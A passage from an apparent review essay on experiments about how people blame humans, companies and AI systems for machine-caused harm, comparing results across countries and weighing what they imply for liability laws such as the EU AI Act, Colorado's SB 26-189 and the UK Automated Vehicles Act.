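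Safety training could distort the answers too. Westwood's AI respondent never agreed with two statements on a questionnaire about wanting chaos, probably because its training discouraged such views. A model that avoids harsh opinions might award lower punitive damages than people would, and punitive damages made up more than four fifths of what the Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay. Because AI companies make these models, researchers would also have to check whether a model assigns less blame to its own maker.

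Asking a model 100,000 times would make the margin of error tiny without removing any of these distortions. Measuring them requires asking real people the same question, which removes most of the saving. Simulations are more useful for choosing which questions to ask. In the political questionnaire, simulated answers were used to decide which questions to put to each real participant and were not counted as anyone's opinion. A researcher on AI liability could similarly use a model to find confusing sentences in a crash story before paying people to judge it.

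### When the survey took place

People who would answer today differ from those who answered in 2017, and even the same individuals have changed since then. Awad and Levine collected their first data, for Study 3, in November 2016, when few participants could have used anything like today's AI. Study 5 dates from March 2019. McGee's crash happened the following month, but the jury did not reach a verdict until August 2025, so a survey taken the week of the crash would have been six years old at the trial.

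The team's own series of studies cannot show whether opinions were changing. The gap was 17.5 points in Study 2 (May 2017) and 16.9 points in Study 1 (September 2017). In January 2019, after the fatal Uber crash and its publicity, it was 10.7 points on Mechanical Turk. But by then the team had also turned the story into a news article, dropped the question about causation and stopped using the copying test. Any of these changes could have reduced the gap.

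Tacconelli and colleagues came closest to repeating a measurement, using the chemotherapy stories, but the panel changed along with the date, so the smaller effects in 2023 may not reflect a change in attitudes. Bernstein's team got similar results a year apart for a radiologist who contradicted a correct AI. Neither comparison provides much evidence about crashes, and a single year is too short to show how blame changes as AI spreads.

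More AI use could change the average effect in the same way as a different sample would. In the invented population, the sentence about the employee adds 25 points among people who use AI at work and 5 among everyone else, so the average effect is 11 points when 30% of people use AI at work. If that share rises to 70% and the new users come to judge as existing users do, the average effect rises to 19 points. Experience could just as well reduce an effect, for example by teaching people that AI makes mistakes.

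To measure such a change, researchers could repeat Study 5's news article with a new YouGov sample, matched in the same way. Repeating the earlier studies would be harder because Mechanical Turk has changed. It stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, as Zhang and colleagues note, and many of its current answers may not come from people. Researchers who have to switch panels could run the same story on the old and new panels in the same month. The difference between the two sets of results would show how much of any change since the original study comes from the switch.

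## Whether blame for machines follows the same pattern across countries

Many of the best-known blame experiments used only American participants, but legislators in Brussels, Tokyo and Beijing also have to decide who pays when a machine causes harm. Few researchers have given people in several countries the same story about a machine. Those who did mostly found effects in the same direction across countries, while the average level of blame varied more. Their samples were often too small to show whether an effect is equally strong in two countries.

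### A war crime in three languages

In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible, because the programmer and the commander did not control the decision and a machine cannot be punished. The philosopher John Danaher later warned that people would still want somebody to blame.

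Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's case into an experiment. In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and the other half read that it was an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

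After exclusions, the study had 103 participants from the US, 87 from Japan and 117 from Germany, all answering in their own languages. The differences between the human and AI versions in the table are given in standard deviations, which measure how much individual ratings vary. The figures for wrongness and for the two parties combined come from an earlier draft, Kneer and Christen (2023).

| Difference between the two versions | US | Japan | Germany |
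|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong the bombing was | 0.28* | 0.07* | 0.04* |
| Moral responsibility: human pilot above AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| Moral responsibility: general who sent an AI above general who sent a human | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Moral responsibility: pilot and general averaged | 0.04* | 0.22* | 0.33* |

*Not statistically significant.

In all three countries, participants considered the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, but they did not consider the bombing less wrong when the pilot was an AI. The AI's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the US and Germany, and not reliably different from the midpoint in Japan.

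Participants held the general more responsible when he sent an AI pilot instead of a human one, but still less responsible than they held a human pilot. American and German participants clearly held him responsible only in the AI version, while Japanese participants did so in both. The AI pilot's lower rating roughly offset the general's higher one, so the average for the two hardly changed. In the bank lending experiments, people also held an employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI. Kneer and Christen did not ask about the programmers or the manufacturer, to whom participants might have shifted some of the general's responsibility.

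The gap between the human and AI pilots was about twice as large in Germany as in the US. A test for differences between the three countries fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.088), and Kneer and Christen emphasise how similar the countries were. But only about 45 to 60 people per country read each version, so the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two countries only if their effects differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is more than the entire effect in the US. The results are good evidence that the effect runs in the same direction in all three countries, but not that it is the same size.

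### A robot that does nothing

Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, compared Japan and the US using a version of the trolley problem. A runaway train in a coal mine is about to kill four miners, and a repairman or a repair robot can save them only by causing another miner's death. Participants said whether it would be morally permissible to act, learned what the repairman or robot decided, and rated the blame from "No blame at all" to "The most blame possible".

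The first experiment had 503 participants, all in Japan. When the robot did nothing, it received an average blame rating of 30.4, compared with 22.0 for the repairman. When they acted, the ratings were close (36.3 for the robot and 38.3 for the repairman). The second experiment used a slightly different dilemma and ran in Japan and the United States at the same time. Its final analysis included 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans from Mechanical Turk. Across both countries, the robot again received more blame than the repairman for doing nothing (23.7 against 14.3) and about the same for acting (42.4 against 41.2).

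| Second experiment | US | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Average blame across all versions | 36.5 | 26.6 |
| Extra blame for a robot that did nothing | 0.24 standard deviations | 0.42 standard deviations |
| The same, among people who thought acting was permissible | 0.51 standard deviations | 0.58 standard deviations |
| Said it was permissible for the robot to act | 54.8% | 50.6% |
| Said it was permissible for the human to act | 56.8% | 39.7% |

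Americans assigned about 10 points more blame overall. The extra blame for the inactive robot was not statistically significant among the Americans alone, but it also did not differ significantly between the countries. Earlier American studies with more than 3,000 participants had found this extra blame, so the weak American result here is probably due to chance.

The countries differed more on what the robot should do. Japanese participants were more willing to let a robot sacrifice one miner than to let a human do so, while Americans made no such distinction. A regulator writing rules for robot behavior could therefore get different answers in the two countries, though people in both distribute blame similarly afterwards.

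The blame results are harder for legislators to apply because they cover only people willing to blame a robot, and legislators need to know about everyone. The researchers excluded anyone whose written answers rejected the robot as a target of moral judgment, for example because it only follows its programming. This removed 25% of the Americans who read about a robot and 19% of the Japanese, but nobody who read about a human. If those people had all given the robot zero blame, its average for doing nothing would have fallen from 23.7 to about 18.6, and the gap with the human would have shrunk from 9.4 points to 4.3.

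People blamed the inactive robot more than a human but held the AI pilot less responsible than a human. Two differences between the studies may explain this. The mining robot acted alone, while the AI pilot had a commander. In the driving experiments, too, machines tend to get more blame when they act alone and less when a human shares the task. The bombing was also plainly a crime, whereas the mining case was a hard dilemma. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can understand why a human would hold back in such a dilemma, but may not extend the same understanding to a robot.

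### Studies from China, Singapore and South Korea

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer difference between countries, this time in blame for the person using the machine. The experiment had 1,802 participants in the US, the UK, China and Singapore. It described a blogger called Robin who skims a post full of harmful disinformation and publishes it, though some participants read about a helpful post instead. Robin wrote the post without AI, with a standard language model, or with one personalised using Robin's own earlier writing. The table shows how much using AI changed how strongly participants blamed Robin for the harmful post, on a 100-point scale.

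| Compared with writing the post without AI | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +11.4 | +5.5 | −3.1 |
| Personalised model | +13.2 | +2.7 | +2.2 |

A programming error spoiled the no-AI versions in Singapore, so there is no equivalent figure there. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the British increases were statistically significant. A significant result in one country and a non-significant one in another may not differ significantly from each other, so this alone does not show that British people punish AI use and Americans do not. For the standard model, the British increase was 5.9 points larger than the American one, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 14. For the personalised model, the difference was 10.5 points, with an interval of about 3 to 18. The difference between Britain and China is clearer, at about 14 points for the standard model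 and 11 for the personalised one.

Earp and colleagues had not predicted the British result and could not explain it. Robin was equally careless in every version, so the AI should have made little difference if people were judging only the failure to check the post. The result also remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' experience with language models. It would need to be replicated before anyone treats it as a national trait, but it does show that an effect can vary between rich countries that share a language.

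Zhai and colleagues found that participants in both China and South Korea assigned extra responsibility to the occupants of driverless cars. They did so whether they imagined being the occupant or judged as outsiders, and whether or not the occupant was present. This is evidence from outside the West that people can be blamed for an automated system they do not control.

Another study from China, *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), measured a broader reaction than blame. It compared responses to discrimination by an AI and by a human, combining what people thought, felt and were inclined to do. Responses to the AI were 0.8 to 0.9 points weaker, depending on whether the discrimination was by education, age or gender. The gap was 0.4 to 0.6 points on the part about moral thinking, which is closest to blame, and about 1 to 1.2 points on the parts about emotion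 and behaviour. Measuring outrage or willingness to protest may therefore overstate how much less people blame an AI.

### The same effect with different averages

Suppose a researcher takes both versions of the delivery robot story to three countries. These are invented average ratings of the grocery chain's blame:

| | Robot chose | Employee approved | Average of the two | Effect of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
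| Country A | 45 | 60 | 52.5 | +15 |
| Country B | 25 | 40 | 32.5 | +15 |
| Country C | 55 | 50 | 52.5 | −5 |

People in country B blame the chain 20 points less than people in country A, but the employee's approval has the same effect on blame in both countries. Average blame is the same in countries A and C, but approval increases the chain's blame in one and reduces it in the other. A researcher who compared only averages would group A with C, even though A and B are the countries where approval has the same effect.

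For most rules about AI, the effect is more useful than the average. A legislator deciding whether a company should owe more when an employee approved the machine's action needs to know whether approval changes people's judgment. The legislator could apply country A's result to country B, but not to country C. The average matters when a decision depends on whether blame is high enough. If people wanted a company to pay only when its blame exceeded 50, approval would change the outcome in country A but not in country B, even though it has the same effect on blame in both.

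A recent experiment on autonomous weapons found this combination of similar effects and different averages, though it measured support for the weapons rather than blame. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports the experiment, in which Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues surveyed people in the US, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support similarly in all four countries, but overall support was higher in China. These results do not show whom people would blame after a mistake, since somebody who supports using such weapons may be especially harsh on a commander who uses them carelessly.

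### What a replication abroad has to keep the same

The first difficulty is that words for blame don't match across languages. English separates "blame", "fault" and "guilt", while the German word *Schuld* can mean any of them. Komatsu and colleagues had one translator put their story into Japanese and another translate it back into English without seeing the original, then corrected the Japanese where the two English texts differed. This catches many mistakes, but a word can translate back correctly and still sound harsher in one language. For example, one translator could turn "blame" into *Schuld* and another could turn it back into "blame", even if German readers took it to mean guilt.

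If the harsher word raises or lowers every rating by the same amount, the effect stays the same size. In the invented example, country B's ratings could differ from country A's only because the translation lowers them all by 20 points. But people in some countries may also avoid the ends of a scale. If their ratings are 60% of those people in country A would give, the chain's scores become 27 and 36, and the 15-point effect shrinks to 9 even though people in both countries hold the same opinions.

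Researchers can check whether people in different countries use the blame scale differently by asking everyone to rate two cases without a machine, such as an employee who hits a cyclist while texting and one who scratches a parked car. Suppose these get 90 and 30 in country A. If people in country B give 70 and 10, they rate everything 20 points lower. If they give 54 and 18, they use a narrower part of the scale, and the researcher can adjust for it. The check works only if people in both countries actually agree on how much blame each employee deserves.

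Reporting effects in standard deviations, as Kneer and Christen did, also corrects for a narrower scale, but it makes the size of an effect depend on how much individual ratings vary. A gap of 1.2 points is 1.2 standard deviations if ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, but only 0.6 if they have one of 2 points. The larger German effect could therefore mean that Germans distinguish more sharply between human and AI pilots, or only that they agree more with one another. Careless answers on one country's panel could also produce the difference.

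Participant panels are rarely comparable across countries. Kneer and Christen used a different crowdworking site in each country. Komatsu and colleagues compared Japanese students, whose average age was 21, with Americans, whose average age was 37, although their first experiment found the same pattern among older Japanese adults. In Earp and colleagues' study, 23% of the people recruited in Britain failed the comprehension check, compared with 6% in China. Either the Chinese participants were more attentive or the Chinese version was easier to understand. The British and American participants came from the same panel, so a difference between panels cannot explain the contrast between those two countries.

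The same word can also make people in different countries picture different machines. Komatsu and colleagues showed participants pictures of six robots and asked which one they had imagined. Japanese participants chose machine-like robots more often than Americans did, but trusted the robot more and were more willing to believe that robots can feel. These impressions did not explain the differences in moral judgments. For driverless cars, researchers would also need to ask whether participants had ever ridden in one.

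National differences in self-blame can affect results when participants judge their own part in a failure. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment in which Japanese participants lost small amounts of money. The researchers caution that Japanese people tend to blame themselves for failures, so people elsewhere might assign more of the responsibility to the robot. A study that asks overseers how responsible they feel may therefore apply less well to other countries than a study that asks outsiders to judge the overseers.

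Research on blame for politicians offers a good model for comparing countries. *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, by Walker, James and colleagues, repeated an earlier Western experiment in its original setting and in Hong Kong and South Korea, with 3,600 participants in total. Without the repeat in the original setting, any change in the results could have come from the passage of time rather than from differences between countries.

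### Beyond rich countries

Kneer and Christen point out that the US, Japan and Germany are all educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and call for tests in many more cultures. Studies in China broaden the evidence, but their online panel members are also used to answering surveys and read the crash stories on a screen.

Research on ordinary wrongdoing suggests that societies can differ in something more basic, which is how much a person's intentions matter to moral judgment. Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, found that people in every society they studied gave some weight to whether a person meant to do harm, but the amount varied greatly. Komatsu and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that the way people process causes and intentions is fairly stable across cultures, while Kneer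 and Christen cite it as evidence that moral judgments can differ. The paper's main finding is the variation, which better supports Kneer and Christen's reading.

This matters for AI because several of the effects depend on intention. For example, participants who read Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking stories blamed the user much less for asking only for money than for ordering the crime. In a society that cares mostly about who set the events in motion, asking only for money might reduce the user's blame much less. The same could apply to an employee who approved a dangerous route by mistake. A result from three rich countries may not describe people in general, even when the three agree closely.

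### Which findings have evidence from outside the US

Where researchers work does not reliably show where their participants live. Joo, who works in Seoul, recruited participants for the first two of the three studies in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) through Prolific, an international panel. In those two studies, people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more, but this finding is not evidence about Koreans. The table therefore counts only findings for which the participants' country is clear.

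| Finding | Evidence from outside the US |
|---|---|
| A human gets more blame than a machine when the human fails to correct its error | Britain (Mei and colleagues) |
| A machine under a human commander gets less responsibility than a human in the same role | Japan and Germany (Kneer and Christen) |
| A machine acting alone gets more blame than a human for doing nothing in a dilemma | Japan (Komatsu and colleagues) |
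| People in driverless cars are held responsible without having control | China and South Korea (Zhai and colleagues) |
| An AI gets more blame when it chooses the crime itself | Britain, in a sample that also included Americans (Carro and Lagnado) |
| A doctor who rejects an AI's standard advice is judged more harshly | Germany, among physicians (Tacconelli and colleagues) |
| A radiologist who contradicts a correct AI is more likely to lose | American participants only (Bernstein and colleagues) |
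| Some of an AI's share of fault moves to the victim or user | American participants only (Nguyen and colleagues) |

Six of these eight main findings have some support from outside the US, but usually from one team and one or two countries. Only the second and third come from experiments that gave the same story to Americans and to people abroad and compared their answers. The British result comes from different stories, and the German physicians are experts rather than members of the public.

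The last two findings are the closest to what an American jury decides, which also makes them the hardest to test abroad. In countries where judges decide such cases, researchers would need different participants and a different legal question, as well as a translation of the story.

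## What a rule-maker can infer from public blame

Even if surveys in every country found that people blame a careless driver more than the machine he was supposed to watch, a legislator would still have to decide whether the driver should bear more of the cost. That decision depends on premises that blame ratings cannot establish, and researchers who recommend policies have not always stated their own.

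### From reduced blame to federal rules

In the best-known recommendation, Awad and Levine argued that federal safety rules might be necessary because juries would tend to clear carmakers when a human had also made a mistake, leaving carmakers with too little pressure to improve their designs. Iyad Rahwan, a member of the team, was slightly more cautious in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, saying that the public "and perhaps the courts" would tend to absolve the technology.

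The argument has five premises:

1. People blame a machine less when a human shares the error.
2. Juries will do the same.
3. Verdicts are the main thing that makes carmakers improve shared-control cars.
4. Carmakers would bear less blame than they should.
5. Federal rules would do better.

There is good evidence for the direction of the effect in the first premise, but "absolve" is a strong word for its size. The national sample rated the machine less than three points below the human.

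The second is doubtful. The Miami jury held Tesla liable even though the driver admitted he wasn't looking. Nguyen and colleagues also cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals. That would work against leniency towards carmakers, although the same jurors were more suspicious of injured people. Awad and Levine accept that jury instructions and expert witnesses can reduce bias, and that news coverage and community leaders will influence how people react to real crashes.

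The team did not test the third premise, and most lawsuits settle before a verdict. Awad and Levine support the premise with history. Before the 1960s, carmakers rarely had to pay when a crash injured a car's occupants, because drivers took the blame. They say top-down regulation was needed to establish "crashworthiness", the idea that a car should protect its occupants in a crash. This history is a good example of blame for drivers sparing manufacturers, but courts also helped establish crashworthiness. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court ruled that a carmaker could be liable for a design that made a driver's injuries worse.

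The fifth premise is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Awad and Levine worry that the public might not press for regulation either, which would give Congress as little reason to act as juries. A safety agency could still act on crash data. Awad and Levine also suggest federal rules for two opposite reasons. At the start of their article, the concern is that juries may be so biased that they hold back automated cars, and at the end it is that juries may be too lenient. The first problem calls for a rule that replaces lawsuits, which could have spared Tesla the Miami verdict. The second calls for a minimum standard that leaves lawsuits in place.

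Their data also point to a problem that harsher juries would not solve. In Study 2, a machine monitor that wrongly swerved into a pedestrian scored about 79 for blame, while one that failed to prevent a death scored 48.5. Suppose a carmaker could prevent 15 deaths a year, but cause ten others, by making its emergency system intervene more readily. Five fewer people would die each year, but the change would remove about 730 points of blame from the machine and add 790. A carmaker that wanted to minimize the machine's total blame would therefore leave the system as it was.

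The fourth premise, which is unstated, is that some larger amount of blame would be correct. Awad and Levine imply this when they call the public's response an "under-reaction". Their data contain one candidate for the correct amount, the higher score that a machine driver received when its monitor was another machine. But someone could reasonably think that a system designed to work with a human monitor deserves less blame than one designed to work without one. Public opinion cannot be the standard either, because juries that shared it would then be right by definition. The correct amount has to come from a view about what liability is for.

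### Reasons to follow public blame

The lawyer Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley gave the classic argument for heeding the public in *The Utility of Desert* (1997). They argued that people obey the law partly because they trust it as a guide to right and wrong. If courts often punish people the community considers blameless, or spare those it considers guilty, people lose this trust and some stop complying. Janice Nadler found some support for this in *Flouting the Law* (2005). People who read about laws they thought unjust said they were more willing to break unrelated laws.

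Christopher Slobogin and Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein were more sceptical after running seven studies for *Putting Desert in Its Place* (2013). Their participants largely agreed on which crimes were worse but not on how severe the punishments should be. The link between how well the law matched people's views on punishment and how willing they were to obey it was complicated and not always positive. Similarly, the beliefs of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors about each party predicted who would get more fault much better than how much fault each would get. A legislature that wanted to follow public opinion on AI would therefore have clearer guidance on which parties should bear more fault than on what percentage each should bear.

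Robinson and Darley were also writing about criminal law. Few people will hear how a court divided damages between a carmaker and a driver's insurer, and even fewer would break the law because of it. Their argument is more relevant to prosecuting overseers, such as the backup driver in the Uber crash, because criminal punishment expresses condemnation in a way that an insurance payment does not.

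In civil cases, rule-makers have a more practical reason to pay attention to public blame. Jurors apply the rules, and they may bend a rule they find unfair. Best and Donohue's comparison of states with and without a cut-off suggests that some already do. A legislature that ignores jurors' sense of fairness may get different results from those it intended.

### Reasons not to

People who read a blame vignette know that somebody got hurt. In a 1988 experiment, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as worse when it turned out badly, a pattern psychologists call outcome bias. Hindsight bias is the related tendency to think, after an event, that it was easier to foresee than it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked some participants whether a city should take precautions against a flood. They told others that a flood had happened and asked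 whether the city had been negligent in not taking those precautions. Three quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions, but most of the second group found the city negligent for not taking them.

Defenders of juries can reply that judges also know the outcome, so taking cases away from juries would not remove the bias this knowledge causes. A regulator who writes a braking standard before any particular crash avoids some of that bias. That is a better argument for federal rules than the finding that people blame machines less, and it applies whether juries are too harsh or too lenient. Researchers could measure the bias by adding a version of the story in which the delivery robot makes the same mistake but narrowly misses the cyclist.

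A second objection is that blame concerns harm that has already happened, while liability can also prevent future accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. People sometimes blame that party already, because they consider whether somebody could have prevented the harm. But they don't usually know what prevention would have cost that person, or whether somebody else could have done it for less.

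### When the most-blamed party is the wrong one to charge

Suppose the grocery chain runs a fleet of self-driving vans, each monitored by an employee. The vans have ten crashes a year, and each costs the victims $1 million. Two precautions are possible:

| Precaution | Who can take it | Cost per year | Crashes prevented | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter shifts, so that employees stay alert | Chain | $6 million | 4 | $4 million |
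| Better automatic braking | Van's maker | $3 million | 8 | $8 million |

Of the two measures, only the better brakes save more than they cost. Now suppose that juries always assign 67% of the fault to the employee, whose share the chain pays, and 33% to the maker, as in the Miami verdict. Better brakes would reduce the maker's payments by 33% of $8 million, or $2.64 million, which is less than their $3 million cost, so the maker does not improve them. Shorter shifts would save the chain only $2.68 million, which is also less than they cost, so the chain does not shorten them, and the vans keep crashing ten times a year.

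The maker would improve the brakes if its share were above 37.5%, the $3 million cost divided by the $8 million of harm prevented. Awad and Levine's fourth premise requires this kind of standard. A third of the fault is too little in this example, but it would be more than enough if the brakes cost $1 million. A legislator can't learn from a survey of blame which case is closer to reality, because that depends on engineering costs and crash rates.

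Economists would object that the chain could pay for the brakes. Better brakes would save it 67% of $8 million, or $5.36 million, so it would gain by paying the maker an extra $3 million. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain easily can reach the efficient result whoever is liable. A company buying a whole fleet may be able to do this, but a private driver like George McGee has little hope of negotiating with Tesla and may not know how well the emergency braking works.

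Incentives also depend on the legal rule. If juries cleared any maker that had improved its brakes, the improvement would save the maker its full $3.3 million share, just enough to make it worthwhile. Charging the maker for every crash would also make the improvement worthwhile, but it would remove the chain's financial reason to take cheap precautions, such as banning employees from using their phones while monitoring.

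### Four laws and the findings that bear on them

Legislators have already made some of these choices. The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* sets the new rules on defective products, including software. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026). Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects some users of self-driving cars from prosecution.

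| Law | When it applies | Who decides disputes |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026 | National courts |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2, 2028, for those in regulated products | National market surveillance authorities, subject to review by courts |
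| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Decisions made on or after January 1, 2027 | Courts in discrimination cases, and the attorney general for duties such as notifying people |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, section 47 | Not yet in force when the Act became law in 2024 | Criminal courts |

The directive's date is a day earlier than many summaries give, because the EU corrected the text in May 2026.

**Product liability in the EU.** The reduced blame for machines matters little here when the victim is a bystander. Under Article 13, a third party's conduct does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes. If a European court found a car defective in a crash like McGee's and valued the losses at the same $129 million, the victims could claim all of it from the carmaker instead of 33%. The driver's share would matter only if the carmaker then tried to recover part of the money from the driver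 under national law. The victim's own fault can still reduce the award, so findings on how people blame victims are more relevant, although judges rather than juries usually decide these cases in Europe.

The directive also departs from public intuition about machines that are supposed to step in. It requires courts to consider a product's failure to prevent damage when that is the product's purpose. Awad and Levine's participants gave a machine monitor its lowest scores for this kind of failure. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the safety that people are "entitled to expect", so a survey of what buyers expect from emergency braking would be more useful than one about blame.

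Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), ignore or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. The stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the relevant evidence comes from studies that count errors, such as Fogliato and colleagues' experiment with veterinary radiologists.

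Arnestad and colleagues found that people blame someone merely for having had the option to take control. A company that adds a stop button to comply with Article 14 might therefore expose its overseer to more blame without making her any more able to prevent harm.

Researchers still have time to influence how companies put Article 14 into practice. The EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies can follow to show they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards, on quality management, had been published. Experts drafting the rest could ask for experiments that measure how often overseers catch a system's mistakes under different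 designs.

Article 14 also has a rule resembling Bernstein's double read. When a system identifies people remotely by features such as their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for uses such as policing. Bernstein's mock jurors were more lenient towards a single radiologist who read a scan twice. That finding is about blame for one person, so it supports neither the requirement for a second person nor the exceptions.

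Under the Colorado law, when somebody sues for discrimination under existing state law, the court must decide what share of the fault belongs to the system's developer and what share to its deployer. The law also voids most contract terms that would shift one company's liability for its own discrimination to the other. The companies therefore have less room to correct a bad division of fault by contract, though they can still buy insurance.

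The experiments offer little guidance on how people would divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer. Nyilasy and colleagues' lending stories involved discrimination, but participants judged an employee and an AI, not a developer. In Nguyen and colleagues' stories, the deployer had also developed the AI. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected developers to pay more. That is closer, but a machine's user is not necessarily a company that chose it to screen job applicants. A lawyer preparing for a Colorado case would need a new experiment with a separate developer and deployer, in which participants divide responsibility in percentages that add up to 100.

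**Users of self-driving cars in the UK.** Section 47 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 departs furthest from what people say in surveys. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, the person in a position to take control commits no offence arising from how the car drives, with some exceptions. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that an "authorised self-driving entity", such as the manufacturer, is responsible for the driving instead. A vehicle that can travel without such a person also needs a licensed operator to oversee it, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. Victims are compensated separately under a 2018 law, mainly through insurers.

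Zhai et al. and Mei et al. found that people often blame humans even when a machine is in full control. If Robinson and Darley are right about criminal law, the UK may lose some public trust the first time a passenger goes unpunished after a death. But punishing a passenger for the car's driving, when the law allowed her to leave the driving to the car, would be hard to defend however many people wanted her punished. The findings are more useful for deciding how to explain the rule to the public than for deciding whether to have it.

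### Whether one experiment can support joint and several liability

Nguyen and colleagues draw a legal rule from their data more directly than Awad and Levine did. They propose that US legislators apply joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and unintentionally cause a single, indivisible harm. The victim could then collect the whole award from any one of them. They base this proposal on evidence that some of the blame for an AI shifts to the victim or user, and that jurors rarely change their findings of fault to exploit the rule.

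The rule would do much more than undo the shift. Under participant C's division of fault for the leaked manuscript, for example, the novelist could collect another $45,000 from the deployer if the user couldn't pay. Of that, $35,000 corresponds to fault the participant assigned to the user from the start, and only $10,000 to the increase in the user's share after the AI was excluded. The novelist would still lose the $15,000 that shifted to her.

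The main reason for the rule is the view that a careless company should bear the risk of a co-defendant who cannot pay, rather than a victim who was less at fault or not at fault. That view may be right, but it has little to do with AI. People held it about car crashes long before chatbots, and many states have limited joint and several liability despite it.

A narrower rule would fit the finding better. Courts could treat a deployer as responsible for its AI's share of the fault, as they treat an employer as responsible for an employee's. Nguyen and colleagues discuss this idea and cite *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), in which a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. Under this rule, participant C's first answer would make the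 deployer responsible for 55% (its own 40% plus the AI's 15%) and leave the novelist with 10%. She could collect $55,000 from the deployer, less than under joint and several liability, but she would no longer be charged for the AI's mistake.

The evidence that jurors would not abuse joint and several liability is also thin, because the data are compatible with a 7.5-percentage-point increase in findings against the deployer. In 1,000 lawsuits over losses of $100,000 each where the deployer had done nothing wrong, that increase would make 75 more deployers liable, for up to $7.5 million in total. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule could slow innovation at small companies. They expect it to make companies of all sizes invest more in preventing harm, but an experiment on jurors cannot test how companies would respond.

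The legal precedents that Nguyen and colleagues cite help only partly. Nevada and Oregon generally make each negligent party pay only its own share but keep joint and several liability for certain cases of pollution and hazardous waste. Legislatures can therefore make such exceptions, but this doesn't show that generative AI deserves one. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Article 12 of the EU directive, but it covers businesses such as manufacturers and importers that are liable for the same defective product, not careless users. Article 13 is a closer match, because it stops the maker of a defective product from paying less when someone else was careless too. Colorado's legislators, by contrast, created no new joint and several liability for developers and deployers in 2026.

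The experiment does support changing what jurors hear, since nobody had told the participants that a deployer should take on its AI's fault. A legislature that wants deployers to answer for their systems could require judges to give jurors that instruction. Researchers could first test the instruction by repeating the study's second round, giving it to a random half of the participants, and seeing whether the AI's share then goes to the deployer.
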